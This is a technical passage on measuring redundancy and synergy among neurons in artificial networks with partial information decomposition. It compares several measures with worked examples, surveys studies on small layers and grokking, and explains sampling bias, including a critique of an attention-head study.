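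$$R_{\mathrm{sx}}=\sum_{x_1,x_2,y}p(x_1,x_2,y)\,\log_2\frac{p(y\mid X_1{=}x_1\ \text{or}\ X_2{=}x_2)}{p(y)}.$$

The fraction is below 1 when this vague information makes the true target value look less likely. Atoms can therefore be negative, which supporters of the approach interpret as misinformation. But the measure gives a value for each individual input and varies smoothly with the probabilities, so it can serve as a training objective.

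Ehrlich and colleagues also extended it to continuous data, with an estimator based on distances between neighbouring data points. The continuous version depends on the relative scale of the two variables, so if one neuron's activations run from 0 to 50 and another's from 0 to 1, the researcher has to decide how to rescale them first.

### Working through the patterns

In the XOR case, each neuron alone gives zero bits about the target, so a non-negative redundancy must also be zero. The whole bit is synergy under I_min, MMI and BROJA. In the copy case, neither neuron adds information about the target beyond what the other gives, so the whole bit is redundancy.

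For AND, the neurons give 0.311 bits each, so MMI sets redundancy to 0.311 and synergy to 0.811 − 0.311 = 0.5.

I_min gives the same result but takes more steps to calculate. When the target is 1, both neurons are on. An active neuron raises the probability of a 1 from a quarter to a half, so the surprise falls from 2 bits to 1 and the specific information is 1 bit. When the target is 0, the initial surprise is 0.415 bits. A given neuron is off two thirds of the time, which reduces the surprise to zero, and on one third of the time, which raises it to 1 bit. The average reduction is ⅔ × 0.415 − ⅓ × 0.585 = 0.082 bits. The two neurons are symmetric, so taking the minimum changes nothing, and redundancy is ¼ × 1 + ¾ × 0.082 = 0.311 bits.

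For BROJA, the minimum comes from a version of the network in which the two neurons always agree. Both are on whenever the target is 1, and both are on one third of the time when the target is 0. Each neuron has the same relation to the target as before, but the second adds nothing to the first, so the pair gives only 0.311 bits. No arrangement can give less, because a pair always gives at least as much information as either neuron alone. Synergy is again 0.811 − 0.311 = 0.5 bits.

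Shared exclusions gives a different answer. If both neurons are off, an observer who learns that at least one is off knows that the target is 0. The probability of a 0 rises from ¾ to 1, a gain of 0.415 bits. If both are on, the observer learns that at least one is on, and the probability of a 1 rises from ¼ to ⅓, also a gain of 0.415 bits. If one is on and the other off, the probability of the correct value falls from ¾ to ⅔, a loss of 0.170 bits. The average over the four combinations is 0.123 bits of redundancy, which leaves 0.189 bits of unique information for each neuron and 0.311 bits of synergy.

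The table lists redundancy, each neuron's unique information, and synergy, in that order. Its last two rows are the mixed example above and the two-bit copy, discussed next.

| Pattern | I_min and MMI | BROJA | Shared exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | −0.585, 0.585, 0.415 |
| Copy | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| AND | 0.311, 0, 0.5 | 0.311, 0, 0.5 | 0.123, 0.189, 0.311 |
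| Shared bit plus XOR | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 0.415, 0.585, 0.415 |
| Two-bit copy | 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.415, 0.585, 0.415 |

### Neurons that code unrelated things

In the two-bit copy, the two neurons are independent, each is on half the time, and the target is the pair of their values. Suppose a language model must choose among "is", "are", "was" and "were", all equally likely. Neuron 1 is on for plural subjects and neuron 2 is on for the past tense. Each gives 1 bit about the correct word, and together they give 2 bits.

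Most people would say that the neurons hold different information. BROJA gives the same result, with 1 bit of unique information for each neuron and no redundancy or synergy. The target determines the values of both neurons, so only one joint distribution preserves each neuron's relation to the target, and there is nothing to minimise over. Under MMI, the redundancy is 1 bit because each neuron gives 1 bit about the target. Under I_min, it is also 1 bit, because each neuron reduces the surprise of every word from 2 bits to 1. With either measure, the equations then require 1 bit of synergy to make the total 2 bits.

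Harder, Salge and Polani raised this objection to I_min soon after its publication and proposed the identity property. It requires that when the target is the joint value of two neurons, their redundancy equals the mutual information between them, which is zero here. Kolchinsky (2019), in *A novel approach to multivariate redundancy and synergy*, notes that this rule is controversial and describes a weaker one by Ince, which requires zero redundancy only when the neurons are independent. I_min and MMI violate both rules.

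*The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* counters that the four target values could just as well be called A, B, C and D, and that information measures usually ignore such labels. Without the labels, nothing marks the target as a pair of separate facts. If the answer is "is", neuron 1 rules out "are" and "were", and neuron 2 rules out "was" and "were", so both rule out "were". Shared exclusions counts this overlap as 0.415 bits of redundancy. Independence alone doesn't show that redundancy is zero either, since many definitions find redundancy between the independent neurons in the AND pattern. Kolchinsky calls this mechanistic redundancy, as opposed to source redundancy, which requires the neurons to be correlated.

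For neurons in a network, though, I think the objection rules out using I_min or MMI alone with a rich target. The three mutual informations are 1, 1 and 2 bits in both the two-bit copy and the example with a shared bit plus an XOR. MMI depends only on these values, so it cannot distinguish a pair that shares one feature and jointly computes another from a pair that codes two unrelated features. I_min and shared exclusions also give identical results for the two cases, and BROJA is the only one of the four definitions that separates them.

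The next token depends on grammar, topic and style, so a search for the most synergistic pairs under MMI could easily return pairs of informative but unrelated neurons. A narrower target, such as whether the verb is plural, helps. Neuron 1 then gives 1 bit about the target and neuron 2 gives none, and I_min, MMI and BROJA all count the whole bit as neuron 1's unique information.

A simulation in *Scalable partial information decomposition for symptom networks via supervised embeddings* (2026) shows the same pattern outside neural networks. I_min and BROJA agreed to several decimal places when two variables contributed to the same part of a target. When the variables contributed to different parts, I_min divided the information between redundancy and synergy, while BROJA classified all of it as unique.

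Agreement between I_min and MMI is therefore weak evidence that a result is robust. *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks* (2022) computed both from binned activations in artificial networks and found them consistent in every experiment, with slightly more synergy under MMI. This suggests that small details of the definition had little effect on the results, but both measures would make the same mistake with unrelated neurons.

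Measures of synergy also disagree about ordinary class detectors. Williams and Beer discuss a distribution that fits a network shown equal numbers of cats, dogs and birds, where one neuron is on only for cats and another only for dogs. Each neuron gives 0.918 bits about the animal, and together they give 1.585 bits, enough to identify it. Synergy is 0.333 bits under I_min, 0.667 under MMI and zero under BROJA.

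BROJA's zero follows from a general rule. If the target fixes the activation of either neuron, no alternative joint distribution exists, so BROJA synergy must be zero. An artificial network usually computes the same activations every time it receives the same input. In that case, if the target is the identity of the input, such as which of 100 images the network saw, every pair of neurons has zero BROJA synergy, whatever the network does. A target that groups many inputs together, such as a label, avoids this.

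### Synergy from noise and from simple addition

BROJA has a weakness in the other direction. If two neurons are noisy detectors of the same feature, and each matches a yes-or-no label 90% of the time with independent errors, each gives 0.531 bits about the label and the two together give 0.742. The neurons have identical relations to the label, so neither has unique information under BROJA. Redundancy is 0.531 bits and the remaining 0.211 bits are synergy, and I_min and MMI give the same split. Here "synergy" means only that a second noisy reading helps to catch errors. Van Santen and colleagues use this example to compare BROJA with the bottom end of the segment, where the pair has 0.320 bits of redundancy, 0.211 bits of unique information each and no synergy.

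Neurons can also look synergistic when their contributions simply add up and neither changes the other's effect on the target. Suppose the target is a later activation equal to the sum of two independent Gaussian neurons and some noise, with each neuron responsible for 40% of the target's variance and the noise for 20%. Barrett's formulas give 0.37 bits for each neuron alone and 1.16 bits for the pair, so the interaction information is 0.42 bits and the MMI synergy is 0.79 bits.

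The synergy arises because information depends on the logarithm of the variance, and so on proportional changes in it. Knowing either neuron removes 40% of the original variance, whether or not the other is known. But the first reduces the variance from 100% to 60%, and the second from 60% to 20%, which is a larger proportional reduction. Barrett notes that the net synergy of two uncorrelated neurons like these would be zero if information were measured as a reduction in variance. Informational synergy therefore depends partly on measuring uncertainty in bits, just as ablation effects depend on the scale of the output. High synergy doesn't show that the network multiplies the neurons, compares them or computes anything like an XOR.

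### Five measures on the same recordings

In *A comparison of partial information decompositions*, Kay, Schulz and Phillips (2022) applied five measures to recordings from 15 rat brain cells. The sources were two currents injected into the same cell, one at the cell body and one at a distant branch, and the target was the number of electrical pulses the cell produced. These sources are inputs to one biological neuron, but the calculation is the same when the sources are two artificial neurons. Kay et al. sorted each current into four levels and the pulse count into 0, 1, or 2 or more. Each cell was recorded normally and again with baclofen, a drug that inhibited the distant branch.

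Besides BROJA and shared exclusions, they used I_dep, whose atoms are also non-negative, and I_ccs and I_pm, whose atoms can be negative. The table gives medians as percentages of the joint information.

| Measure | Synergy, normal | Synergy, baclofen | Redundancy, normal | Redundancy, baclofen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BROJA | 38.6 | 21.1 | 11.9 | 5.0 |
| I_dep | 32.2 | 17.7 | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| I_ccs | 34.3 | 23.2 | 7.4 | 4.7 |
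| Shared exclusions | 65.1 | 58.7 | 38.3 | 42.9 |
| I_pm | 112.4 | 106.3 | 86.6 | 88.4 |

The estimates of synergy differ by more than a factor of three. Under I_pm, synergy exceeds 100% of the total, which is possible because the unique information of both currents is negative. Yet all five measures show a statistically significant fall in synergy with the drug. For redundancy, BROJA, I_dep and I_ccs show a significant fall, shared exclusions shows a significant rise, and I_pm shows no significant change.

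Kay and colleagues did not include MMI, but their figures are enough to calculate it. The current at the cell body was the more informative of the two in every cell, so MMI synergy equals the information that the other current adds, a median of 38.8% under normal conditions, which is almost the same as BROJA. The lower end of the segment is the interaction information, with a median of 26.9%. Every measure with non-negative atoms must therefore give a median between 26.9% and 38.8%. The range is narrow because the segment can't be longer than the information that the less informative current carried on its own, about 16% of the total.

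The large values from shared exclusions probably have the same cause. In the verb example with the narrow target, neuron 2 gives no information about whether the verb is plural. Shared exclusions still assigns the pair 0.415 bits of redundancy and 0.415 bits of synergy, with −0.415 bits of unique information for neuron 2 offsetting the redundancy. A weak source can therefore raise both redundancy and synergy. The distant current in the recordings follows this pattern, with a median of −24.2% unique information.

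### Matching the measure to the question

Interaction information is a good first test for whether a pair has any synergy. If it is positive, the pair has synergy under every definition with non-negative atoms. The two ends of the segment also require no extra computation, and if they are close together, the choice of definition hardly matters.

If they are far apart, BROJA is the best measure of whether one neuron could replace another as a source of information about the target. It suits a pair of neurons with a few activation bins each and a target such as a class label. It is also the only one of the four measures that keeps unrelated features apart. Its non-negative decomposition does not extend to three or more neurons, where some of the desirable properties conflict.

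MMI is more practical for screening thousands of pairs with continuous activations, and some studies of language models use it for that reason. Its synergy is best understood as the information that the weaker neuron adds to the stronger one. MMI gives the largest synergy of any non-negative definition, so a low value is strong evidence against synergy. A high value should be checked with a second calculation, using BROJA or a narrower target.

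Shared exclusions suits questions about individual inputs, such as which prompts make two neurons redundant. It also suits training objectives that need a gradient. Its values cannot be compared with those of the other three measures. I_min is mainly useful for comparison with earlier work, since BROJA needs the same binned data and avoids the problem with the two-bit copy.

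## Measuring information in groups of three or more neurons

A pair of neurons can look synergistic just because the researcher left out a third. In the earlier example, neurons A and B form an XOR pair for the label "odd", and neuron C holds the same label by itself. Recording only A and B shows one bit of synergy. Adding C shows that the same bit is available from C alone or from A and B together, so it is both synergistic and redundant. Four atoms cannot describe this case. Three neurons require 18, and the number grows so fast that a full decomposition is practical only for groups of up to five.

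### The 18 atoms for three neurons

Each atom is identified by the smallest groups of neurons that can each supply its information. In Williams and Beer's notation, {3}{12} stands for information that an observer can get from neuron 3 alone or from neurons 1 and 2 together, but not from neuron 1 or neuron 2 alone. The atoms take eight forms, and renumbering the neurons in these forms gives all 18 atoms.

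| Atom | Where an observer can find the information | Atoms of this form |
|---|---|---|
| {1}{2}{3} | In any one of the three neurons | 1 |
| {1}{2} | In neuron 1 alone or neuron 2 alone, but not in neuron 3 alone | 3 |
| {1}{23} | In neuron 1 alone, or in neurons 2 and 3 together | 3 |
| {1} | Only in neuron 1, and not even in neurons 2 and 3 together | 3 |
| {12}{13}{23} | In any two of the neurons, but in no single one | 1 |
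| {12}{13} | In neuron 1 together with either of the others | 3 |
| {12} | In neurons 1 and 2 together, but in no other pair | 3 |
| {123} | Only in all three together | 1 |

The simplest example of {123} is parity, where the target is 1 when an odd number of the three neurons are on. An example of {12}{13}{23} has three classes, numbered 0, 1 and 2, and three neurons whose activation levels are numbered the same way. Neuron 1 takes a random level, neuron 2 takes that level plus the class, and neuron 3 takes it plus twice the class, with both sums modulo 3. Any two activations determine the class, but a single activation gives no information about it.

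A measurement on neurons 1 and 2 alone mixes several of these atoms. The measured synergy is the sum of {12}, {12}{13}, {12}{23}, {12}{13}{23} and {3}{12}. The atom {3}{12} is information that neuron 3 holds by itself, like C in the example above. The measured unique information of neuron 1 likewise includes any information that neurons 1 and 3 both hold but neuron 2 does not.

### Calculating the atoms

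The atoms form a lattice, a partial ordering with {1}{2}{3} at the bottom and {123} at the top. One atom lies below another if every group listed in the upper atom contains a group listed in the lower one. A definition of redundancy, *I*∩, gives one value for each position in the lattice, and that value covers the atom at that position and all the atoms below it. A researcher can therefore start at the bottom and work upwards by subtraction:

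$$\Pi(\alpha)=I_\cap(\alpha)-\sum_{\beta\prec\alpha}\Pi(\beta),$$

where Π(α) is the size of atom α and the sum runs over all atoms below it.

MMI extends easily to this setting. The redundancy at each position is the smallest mutual information among the groups listed there. For A, B and C, any position that lists A or B on its own has a redundancy of zero. At {C}{AB}, neuron C and the pair each give 1 bit, so the redundancy is 1 bit. All the atoms below it are zero, so the atom at {C}{AB} is 1 bit. The redundancy at {C} is also 1 bit, and subtracting the bit already assigned to {C}{AB} leaves an atom of zero.

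The difficulty is the size of the lattice. Each subset of neurons gives one equation, for its mutual information with the target. As neurons are added, the number of atoms grows much faster than the number of equations.

| Neurons | Atoms | Equations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 18 | 7 |
| 4 | 166 | 15 |
| 5 | 7,579 | 31 |
| 6 | 7,828,352 | 63 |

For a pair of neurons, the definition of redundancy determines one unknown. For three neurons it determines 11, and for five it determines 7,548, so the choice of definition affects the result far more in larger groups.

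### Properties that cannot hold together

Larger groups also create a logical problem. Three requirements for a decomposition seem reasonable:

- No atom is negative.
- Relabelling the values of a neuron or the target changes nothing.
- Two independent neurons have no redundancy about a target that is simply their joint value.

BROJA satisfies all three for pairs of neurons, but Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025) prove in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* that no measure can do so for three or more. Their proof strengthens an earlier result by Rauh and colleagues.

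The counterexample adds a third neuron to the earlier case of a model that chooses among "is", "are", "was" and "were". Neuron 1 is on for plural subjects and neuron 2 is on for the past tense. Neuron 3 is on when exactly one of the other two is on, which happens for "are" and "was". Each neuron gives 1 bit about the word, and any two of them identify it.

The three neurons' separate contributions add up to 3 bits, but the word has only 2 bits of entropy. If no atom is negative, the contributions must overlap, so at least one pair of neurons has some redundancy. But the neurons in every pair are independent, and the word is only a relabelling of the pair's joint value, because each determines the other. The requirement for independent neurons therefore sets the redundancy of every pair to zero, which contradicts the need for at least one pair to have some.

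I_min and MMI avoid the contradiction by assigning 1 bit to {1}{2}{3} and 1 bit to {12}{13}{23}. They therefore count half of the information as common to all three neurons, even though no two of them are correlated.

Matthias and colleagues also prove that a conflict involving the chain rule arises even for pairs. The chain rule requires the redundancy about a two-part target to equal the redundancy about one part plus the redundancy about the other part given the first. Ordinary mutual information obeys a rule of this form. One example is an XOR pair with a target consisting of neuron 1's activation and the XOR label.

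If one starts with neuron 1's activation, both redundancy terms are zero, because neuron 2 gives no information about the activation and an observer who already knows it learns nothing more from neuron 1. If one starts with the label instead, neither neuron alone gives any information about it, but once the label is known, each neuron determines neuron 1's activation, so the redundancy is 1 bit. Only the order of the two parts has changed, so no measure can combine the chain rule with non-negative atoms and insensitivity to relabelling.

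All the measures in the next table are insensitive to relabelling, so they differ in which of the other properties they lack.

| Measure | No negative atoms | No redundancy between independent neurons | Chain rule | Works for more than two neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I_min | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| BROJA | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Shared exclusions | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| I_ccs | No | Yes | No | Yes |

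Matthias and colleagues accept negative atoms only if they have a clear interpretation, such as misinformation in the case of shared exclusions. For example, when both neurons in an XOR pair are off, knowing only that at least one is off lowers the probability of the correct target from 1/2 to 1/3, so the redundancy is negative.

They do not conclude that researchers should abandon PID, since a researcher can choose a measure for its purpose and accept the property it lacks. BROJA, for example, violates the chain rule but answers a clear question about decisions. They also cite infomorphic networks, in which each neuron learns by optimising a goal built from PID atoms. These networks learn well on several kinds of task, even if people dispute whether the atoms really measure redundancy or synergy.

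That reply is convincing for a training goal, which only has to produce a good network. It is less convincing for a claim about what a group of neurons contains, because two researchers with different purposes could report different amounts of synergy for the same recordings. Riedl and Rosas also conclude that no measure is best in every case, and they recommend choosing one based on subject knowledge and the type of data. A result for three or more neurons is therefore incomplete without the name of the measure. However, the proofs rule out only measures that have all the desired properties for every possible distribution. A measure could still have them all on the recordings of a particular network, especially if no neuron is an exact XOR of two others.

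A more radical response is to change the equations. Kolchinsky's decomposition does not require the atoms to add up to the total information, and Matthias and colleagues object that at least one atom then cannot mean what its name suggests. Gottwald and Braun (2024), in *On the Structure of Information*, reject the idea that amounts of information add up like parts of a whole. In their scheme, a neuron's unique information depends on whether the observer has already read the other neurons, so it cannot be calculated by subtracting redundancy from a total.

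### O-information

Riedl and Rosas list four ways around the size of the lattice. A researcher can compute only a few selected atoms, use a reduced decomposition with fewer terms, decompose many small subsets and combine the results, or replace the atoms with a summary number. O-information, which Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying high-order interdependencies via multivariate extensions of the mutual information*, introduced, is a summary number for a group of *n* neurons:

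$$\Omega=(n-2)\,H(X_1,\dots,X_n)+\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left[H(X_j)-H(X_{-j})\right].$$

Here *X*₋ⱼ stands for all the neurons except neuron *j*. As with co-information, a positive value means that redundancy dominates. Computing the measure for a group of ten neurons requires only 21 entropies.

Suppose that neurons 1 and 2 are independent, each is on half the time, and neuron 3 is their XOR. Each neuron has an entropy of 1 bit. Any two have 2 bits, and so do all three together, because the third adds nothing new. The O-information is

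$$\Omega=1\times 2+3\times(1-2)=-1.$$

If the three neurons are copies of one another, every entropy in the formula is 1 bit, and Ω = 1 × 1 + 3 × (1 − 1) = +1. For *n* on-or-off neurons, the limits of Ω are −(*n* − 2) and *n* − 2, or −1 and +1 for three neurons, and only an XOR pattern and a set of copies reach them. The many-variable version of interaction information lacks this consistency, because its value for an XOR pattern alternates between −1 and +1 as neurons are added.

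O-information has no target variable, so a score of −1 shows that one neuron is the XOR of the other two whether or not that relation is relevant to the network's task. To measure interactions that involve a label, a researcher can add the label as a variable. With two neurons and a label, O-information equals co-information.

The redundancy-synergy index is an alternative that measures information about a chosen target. It adds up the information that each neuron gives about the target and subtracts the information that the whole group gives. In the four-word example, this is 3 − 2 = 1. *Characterising directed and undirected metrics of high-order interdependence* (2024) shows that the index and the O-information are equal for three variables but generally not for more. For example, with three neurons and their parity as the target, the index is −1 and the O-information is −2.

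Like interaction information, O-information measures only the net balance between redundancy and synergy, so groups with different structures can have the same value. Rosas and colleagues prove that the values of independent subgroups add up. Six neurons therefore score zero if three are copies of one another and the other three form a separate XOR triple. They also score zero if they form three separate pairs.

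### Representational complexity

Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations*, proposed a summary that does refer to a target. Representational complexity is roughly the number of neurons that an observer must read together to obtain an average piece of information about the target:

$$C=\frac{1}{I(X_1,\dots,X_n;Y)}\sum_\alpha \Pi(\alpha)\,m(\alpha),$$

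where *m*(α) is the size of the smallest group listed in atom α. For {3}{12} this is 1, because neuron 3 is enough, and for {12}{13} it is 2. The group of A, B and C therefore has a complexity of 1, even though A and B form an XOR pair. A layer with one neuron for each class also has a complexity of 1.

The complexity depends on how redundancy is defined. In the original two-neuron version of the four-word example, the atoms in the previous section give a complexity of 1 under BROJA, 1.21 under shared exclusions, and 1.5 under I_min or MMI. Ehrlich and colleagues used shared exclusions. With this measure, the result also depends on the number of activation levels. An XOR pair scores 1.89 when each neuron has eight levels, close to the expected 2, but 1.42 when the neurons are either on or off. The parity of three eight-level neurons scores 2.83. Comparisons are therefore safest between layers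 with the same number of levels.

With I_min, one can calculate the complexity without the full lattice. Takimoto (2020), in *An Approximation Scheme for Multivariate Information based on Partial Information Decomposition*, defined *I*⁽ᵏ⁾ as the information available from groups of at most *k* neurons, and showed that under I_min it has a simple form. For each target value, one takes the group of *k* neurons with the highest specific information, and then averages over target values. It follows that

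$$C_{\min}=n-\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\frac{I^{(k)}}{I^{(n)}}.$$

Ten neurons require calculations for only 1,023 subsets, but the result has the same problem as I_min with neurons that code unrelated things. In Takimoto's simulations with five on-or-off variables, the values for small *k* were also less biased with few samples. Stopping at a small *k* works badly when most of the information is in larger combinations.

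### Experiments on small layers

The main studies that applied these tools to hidden neurons date from 2017 to 2024 and used small networks. Tax, Mediano and Shanahan (2017), in *The Partial Information Decomposition of Generative Neural Network Models*, followed neurons in generative networks, which learn to produce data like their training examples. The neurons learned redundant information about the target in a short early phase, then specialised, each learning unique information. The decomposition covered pairs of neurons, so it could not detect information that only three or more neurons supply together.

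Ehrlich and colleagues instead decomposed entire layers. They trained a network with seven fully connected layers on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and narrowed three successive hidden layers to five neurons each so they could compute all 7,579 atoms. They rounded each neuron's activation to one of eight levels during training and analysis. Without this rounding, almost every image would produce its own activation pattern. The pattern would then identify the image and therefore its label, so the mutual information with the label would stay constant however well the network had learned.

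Over 20 training runs, the networks averaged 99.9% accuracy on the training images and 95.1% on new ones. Representational complexity fell during training and was lower in later layers, so by the end more of the information about the digit was available from single neurons. Ten runs of a convolutional network on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, showed the same trends in its last five-neuron layers after an early plateau. The complexity ended close to 1. These networks reached only 68.9% accuracy on new photographs.

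The team also trained the digit network on randomly assigned labels, which it could only memorise. Complexity peaked after about 200 epochs, or passes through the training data, as training accuracy rose. It then fell on the training images but stayed much higher on the test images. This difference could be a sign of memorisation, but the team leaves that question for further research.

The evidence is stronger for the decrease during training than for the ordering of the layers. A related measure by Reing and colleagues uses averages of conditional entropy instead of PID atoms. It also fell, but only early in training, and it showed no consistent order across the same three layers.

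Ehrlich and colleagues argue that pairwise studies miss important interactions early in training, because complexity was high then. More recent work on language models has the same limit. Riedl and Rosas point out that the main study of synergistic attention heads decomposed every pair of heads, so its claims concern only synergy between two heads.

### Layers with more than five neurons

Researchers can analyze a wider layer by decomposing a random sample of its neurons. Ehrlich and colleagues sampled five of the ten neurons in an earlier layer of the digit network, using 26 random choices for each of 20 training runs. Complexity again fell during training, but it varied widely between samples. The sampled value can be lower than the true one, because five neurons cannot show information that takes six to read. It can also be higher, because two sampled neurons may look synergistic while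 an unsampled neuron holds the same information alone, as with A, B and C.

The alternative is to merge neurons into larger units. If each unit consists of *d* neurons and keeps all their activations, the true complexity lies between the merged value and *d* times that value. Merging the ten neurons into five pairs therefore leaves the complexity uncertain by at most a factor of two. Merging 250 neurons into five units of 50 would leave it uncertain by up to a factor of 50, which is too much to be useful.

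### Clustering a 250-neuron layer

Grokking is delayed generalisation, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later begins to answer new ones correctly. In *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024) used O-information to study a wider hidden layer, with 250 neurons. They trained networks to add two numbers modulo 97 on 40% of all possible sums, with five random starting points for each setting.

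An algorithm grouped the 250 neurons into ten clusters with similar activations, so each input gave ten numbers instead of 250. The team then searched every combination of two to ten clusters for the lowest O-information, which they took as the network's synergy, and the highest, which they took as its redundancy. O-information is always zero for two variables, so only the 968 combinations of three or more clusters could give a nonzero value.

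At first, redundancy was high and synergy low. Synergy then rose quickly while redundancy fell. What happened next depended on weight decay, a setting that keeps a network's weights small. With a weight decay of 2.0, synergy reached a larger peak and the network generalised directly afterwards. With 0.1, synergy dropped and rose a second time before the network generalised. With 10 or 50, synergy was lower and the network never generalised. Clauw and colleagues suggest that an early peak in synergy may predict grokking, but say this needs more models and statistical tests.

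They also retrained the most synergistic clusters with all other neurons set to zero. With a weight decay of 2.0, this smaller network generalised in fewer epochs than the original. But a network made of the remaining neurons did not perform very differently, so the test is only weak evidence that the synergistic clusters were responsible for the faster generalisation.

After clustering, the result describes groups of neurons rather than single neurons. A synergistic combination of three clusters involves 75 neurons on average, and we cannot tell from it which of them matter or whether any three single neurons are synergistic. Each cluster is also reduced to a single number per input, which can discard differences between its neurons. The limits that Ehrlich and colleagues proved do not apply here because they concern a different measure and assume that a merged unit keeps every activation.

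Clustering similar neurons also removes redundancy before the measurement, which can reverse the sign of the O-information. Suppose that five neurons are copies of one another, a sixth is independent of them, and a seventh is the XOR of the sixth and any one of the copies. The O-information of the seven neurons is +3, so redundancy dominates. Merging the five copies into one cluster leaves three variables related by XOR, and their O-information is −1, so synergy dominates. A study can therefore find synergy between clusters in a layer where redundancy between neurons dominates.

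The estimator also limits which kinds of synergy can be detected. *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems* (2026) notes that estimates of these quantities typically rely on Gaussian assumptions. Clauw and colleagues used a method of this type, the Gaussian copula, which rescales each variable and then describes the whole group by the correlations between pairs. In an XOR pattern these correlations are all zero, so the method would report an O-information of zero instead of −1. The synergy it found must have come from patterns that affect pairwise correlations, such as one cluster's activation being close to the sum of two others. The calculation also included no target, so it measured synergy among the clusters' activations, not synergy about the answer to the sum.

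### O-information between output scores

Pomarico, Cilli and colleagues (2025), in *Transfer entropy and O-information to detect grokking*, applied the measure to tensor networks, classifiers that consist of a chain of small arrays and use methods from quantum physics. Their variables were the scores for three classes rather than hidden neurons. One classifier had to distinguish dresses, sneakers and bags in 6-by-6-pixel images, and the other three kinds of farmland in satellite data.

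The O-information of both classifiers began strongly negative. For the clothing images, it jumped above zero around the eighth or ninth training sweep, when accuracy also improved. For the satellite data, it rose around the 46th sweep but stayed negative, and that classifier did poorly on new data. The team interprets positive O-information as a sign of successful learning.

Two tasks are not enough to establish this, and the clothing classifier generalised only partly, with accuracy on new images of about 90% for sneakers but below 10% for bags. A classifier can also be accurate without positive O-information. For example, if three classes are equally common and a perfect classifier always scores the right class 1 and the others 0, the O-information of its scores is −0.415 bits.

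## Correcting bias when information is estimated from samples

The worked examples so far used exact probabilities. A researcher studying a real network has a limited number of recordings and usually substitutes observed frequencies for the true probabilities. On average, this plug-in estimator overestimates information, and synergy much more than redundancy. Two neurons that have nothing to do with a label or with each other can therefore look weakly synergistic.

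### How small samples create information

Suppose someone tosses two independent fair coins together twice. A quarter of the time, both coins change sides between tosses. The first coin's result then appears to determine the second coin's, and the plug-in estimate of mutual information is 1 bit. Otherwise the estimate is zero, so it averages 0.25 bits, although the true value is zero. The estimate is never negative, so no sample can offset the overestimates in others. Averaging over many pairs of neurons reduces random scatter but does not remove this systematic error, the bias.

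Ince, Schultz and Panzeri (2015), in *Estimating Information-Theoretic Quantities*, give an approximation for the bias. If every activation pattern can occur with every target class, it simplifies to

$$\text{bias}=\frac{(R-1)(S-1)}{2N\ln 2}\ \text{bits},$$

where *R* is the number of possible activation patterns, *S* the number of target classes and *N* the number of samples. The table applies it to neurons that carry no information, with eight activation bins each, two classes and 1,000 samples.

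| Recorded together | Patterns | Samples per pattern and class | False information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron | 8 | 62.5 | 0.005 |
| Two neurons | 64 | 7.8 | 0.045 |
| Three neurons | 512 | 1.0 | 0.37 |

Subtracting the two single values from the joint value leaves about 0.035 bits of false net synergy for the pair. Halving the number of samples doubles this bias, and doubling the number of bins roughly quadruples it. For three neurons, the formula gives only a rough estimate because it assumes that every combination occurs many times. The actual bias in that case is slightly above 0.4 bits, for a label with only 1 bit of entropy.

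Lorenz, Engel and colleagues (2026) extended this analysis to the separate PID atoms in *Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions*. For a pair with *R* bins per neuron, the bias of synergy grows as *SR*²/*N*, while that of redundancy grows at most as *SR*/*N*. Under BROJA and MMI, redundancy depends only on how each neuron separately relates to the target, so estimating it requires only two small tables, one for each neuron with the target, while estimating synergy also requires the large table for the pair. With three neurons, the bias of the three-way synergy grows as *SR*³/*N*.

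The team then measured the bias in three sets of animal recordings. The bias in synergy was about 60%, 200% and 800% of the corrected value, while redundancy hardly changed. In the first data set, 6,209 pairs of neurons from mouse auditory cortex, synergy was higher than redundancy before the correction but lower after it. The third data set had the largest relative bias despite an average of 43,092 samples per session, probably because its target was one of 399 sounds. The bias can therefore be large even with many samples if the target has many classes.

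### When every sample is different

The formula fails when most patterns occur only once. If every sample has a different pattern, the estimate no longer depends on the network.

This problem appears to have affected Bouchaffra's (2026) study of attention heads, *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, which gave 500 mathematical word problems to three language models. Bouchaffra recorded which positions received the most attention from each head, encoded them as a discrete symbol, and computed the plug-in mutual information between heads. In the first layer of BERT, an early language model from Google, almost every pair of heads scored about 6.215. Bouchaffra interprets this as uniform redundancy.

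The scores are in nats, and a plug-in entropy from 500 samples cannot exceed ln 500, or 6.215 nats. It reaches this maximum only if all 500 symbols are different. The mutual information between two heads cannot exceed the entropy of either, so a score of 6.215 requires 500 different symbols from each head. One repeated symbol in one head would lower the score to 6.212. Four such repeats would lower it to 6.204, the one smaller value that Bouchaffra mentions and attributes to sampling noise.

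The paper does not give the number of distinct symbols. It describes the symbol both as the index of the single most-attended position and as a sequence of such indices, but only the sequence fits the scores. A single index could not take 500 different values, because BERT accepts at most 512 tokens and these problems are much shorter. A sequence would almost always differ between problems.

The estimate of 6.215 therefore reflects the sample size and is not evidence of a connection between the heads. Shuffling one head's symbols among the 500 problems would destroy any real connection between them, but the estimate would still be 6.215.

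Bouchaffra also found a negative dividend for every triple of heads, and took this as evidence of higher-order redundancy. Heads that never repeat a symbol also produce a negative dividend, because all seven entropies in the calculation equal 6.215 and the paper's formula gives −6.215. If only one head repeats symbols, the formula gives minus that head's entropy. In GPT-2, a triple that included a head with an entropy of about 5.4 had a dividend of −5.403.

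Extreme undersampling has the opposite effect to milder undersampling. If only the table for the pair is too sparse, the pair seems to carry more information than its members do, which looks like synergy. If the data are so sparse that each member's own pattern identifies the sample, each member seems to carry all the information, which looks like redundancy.

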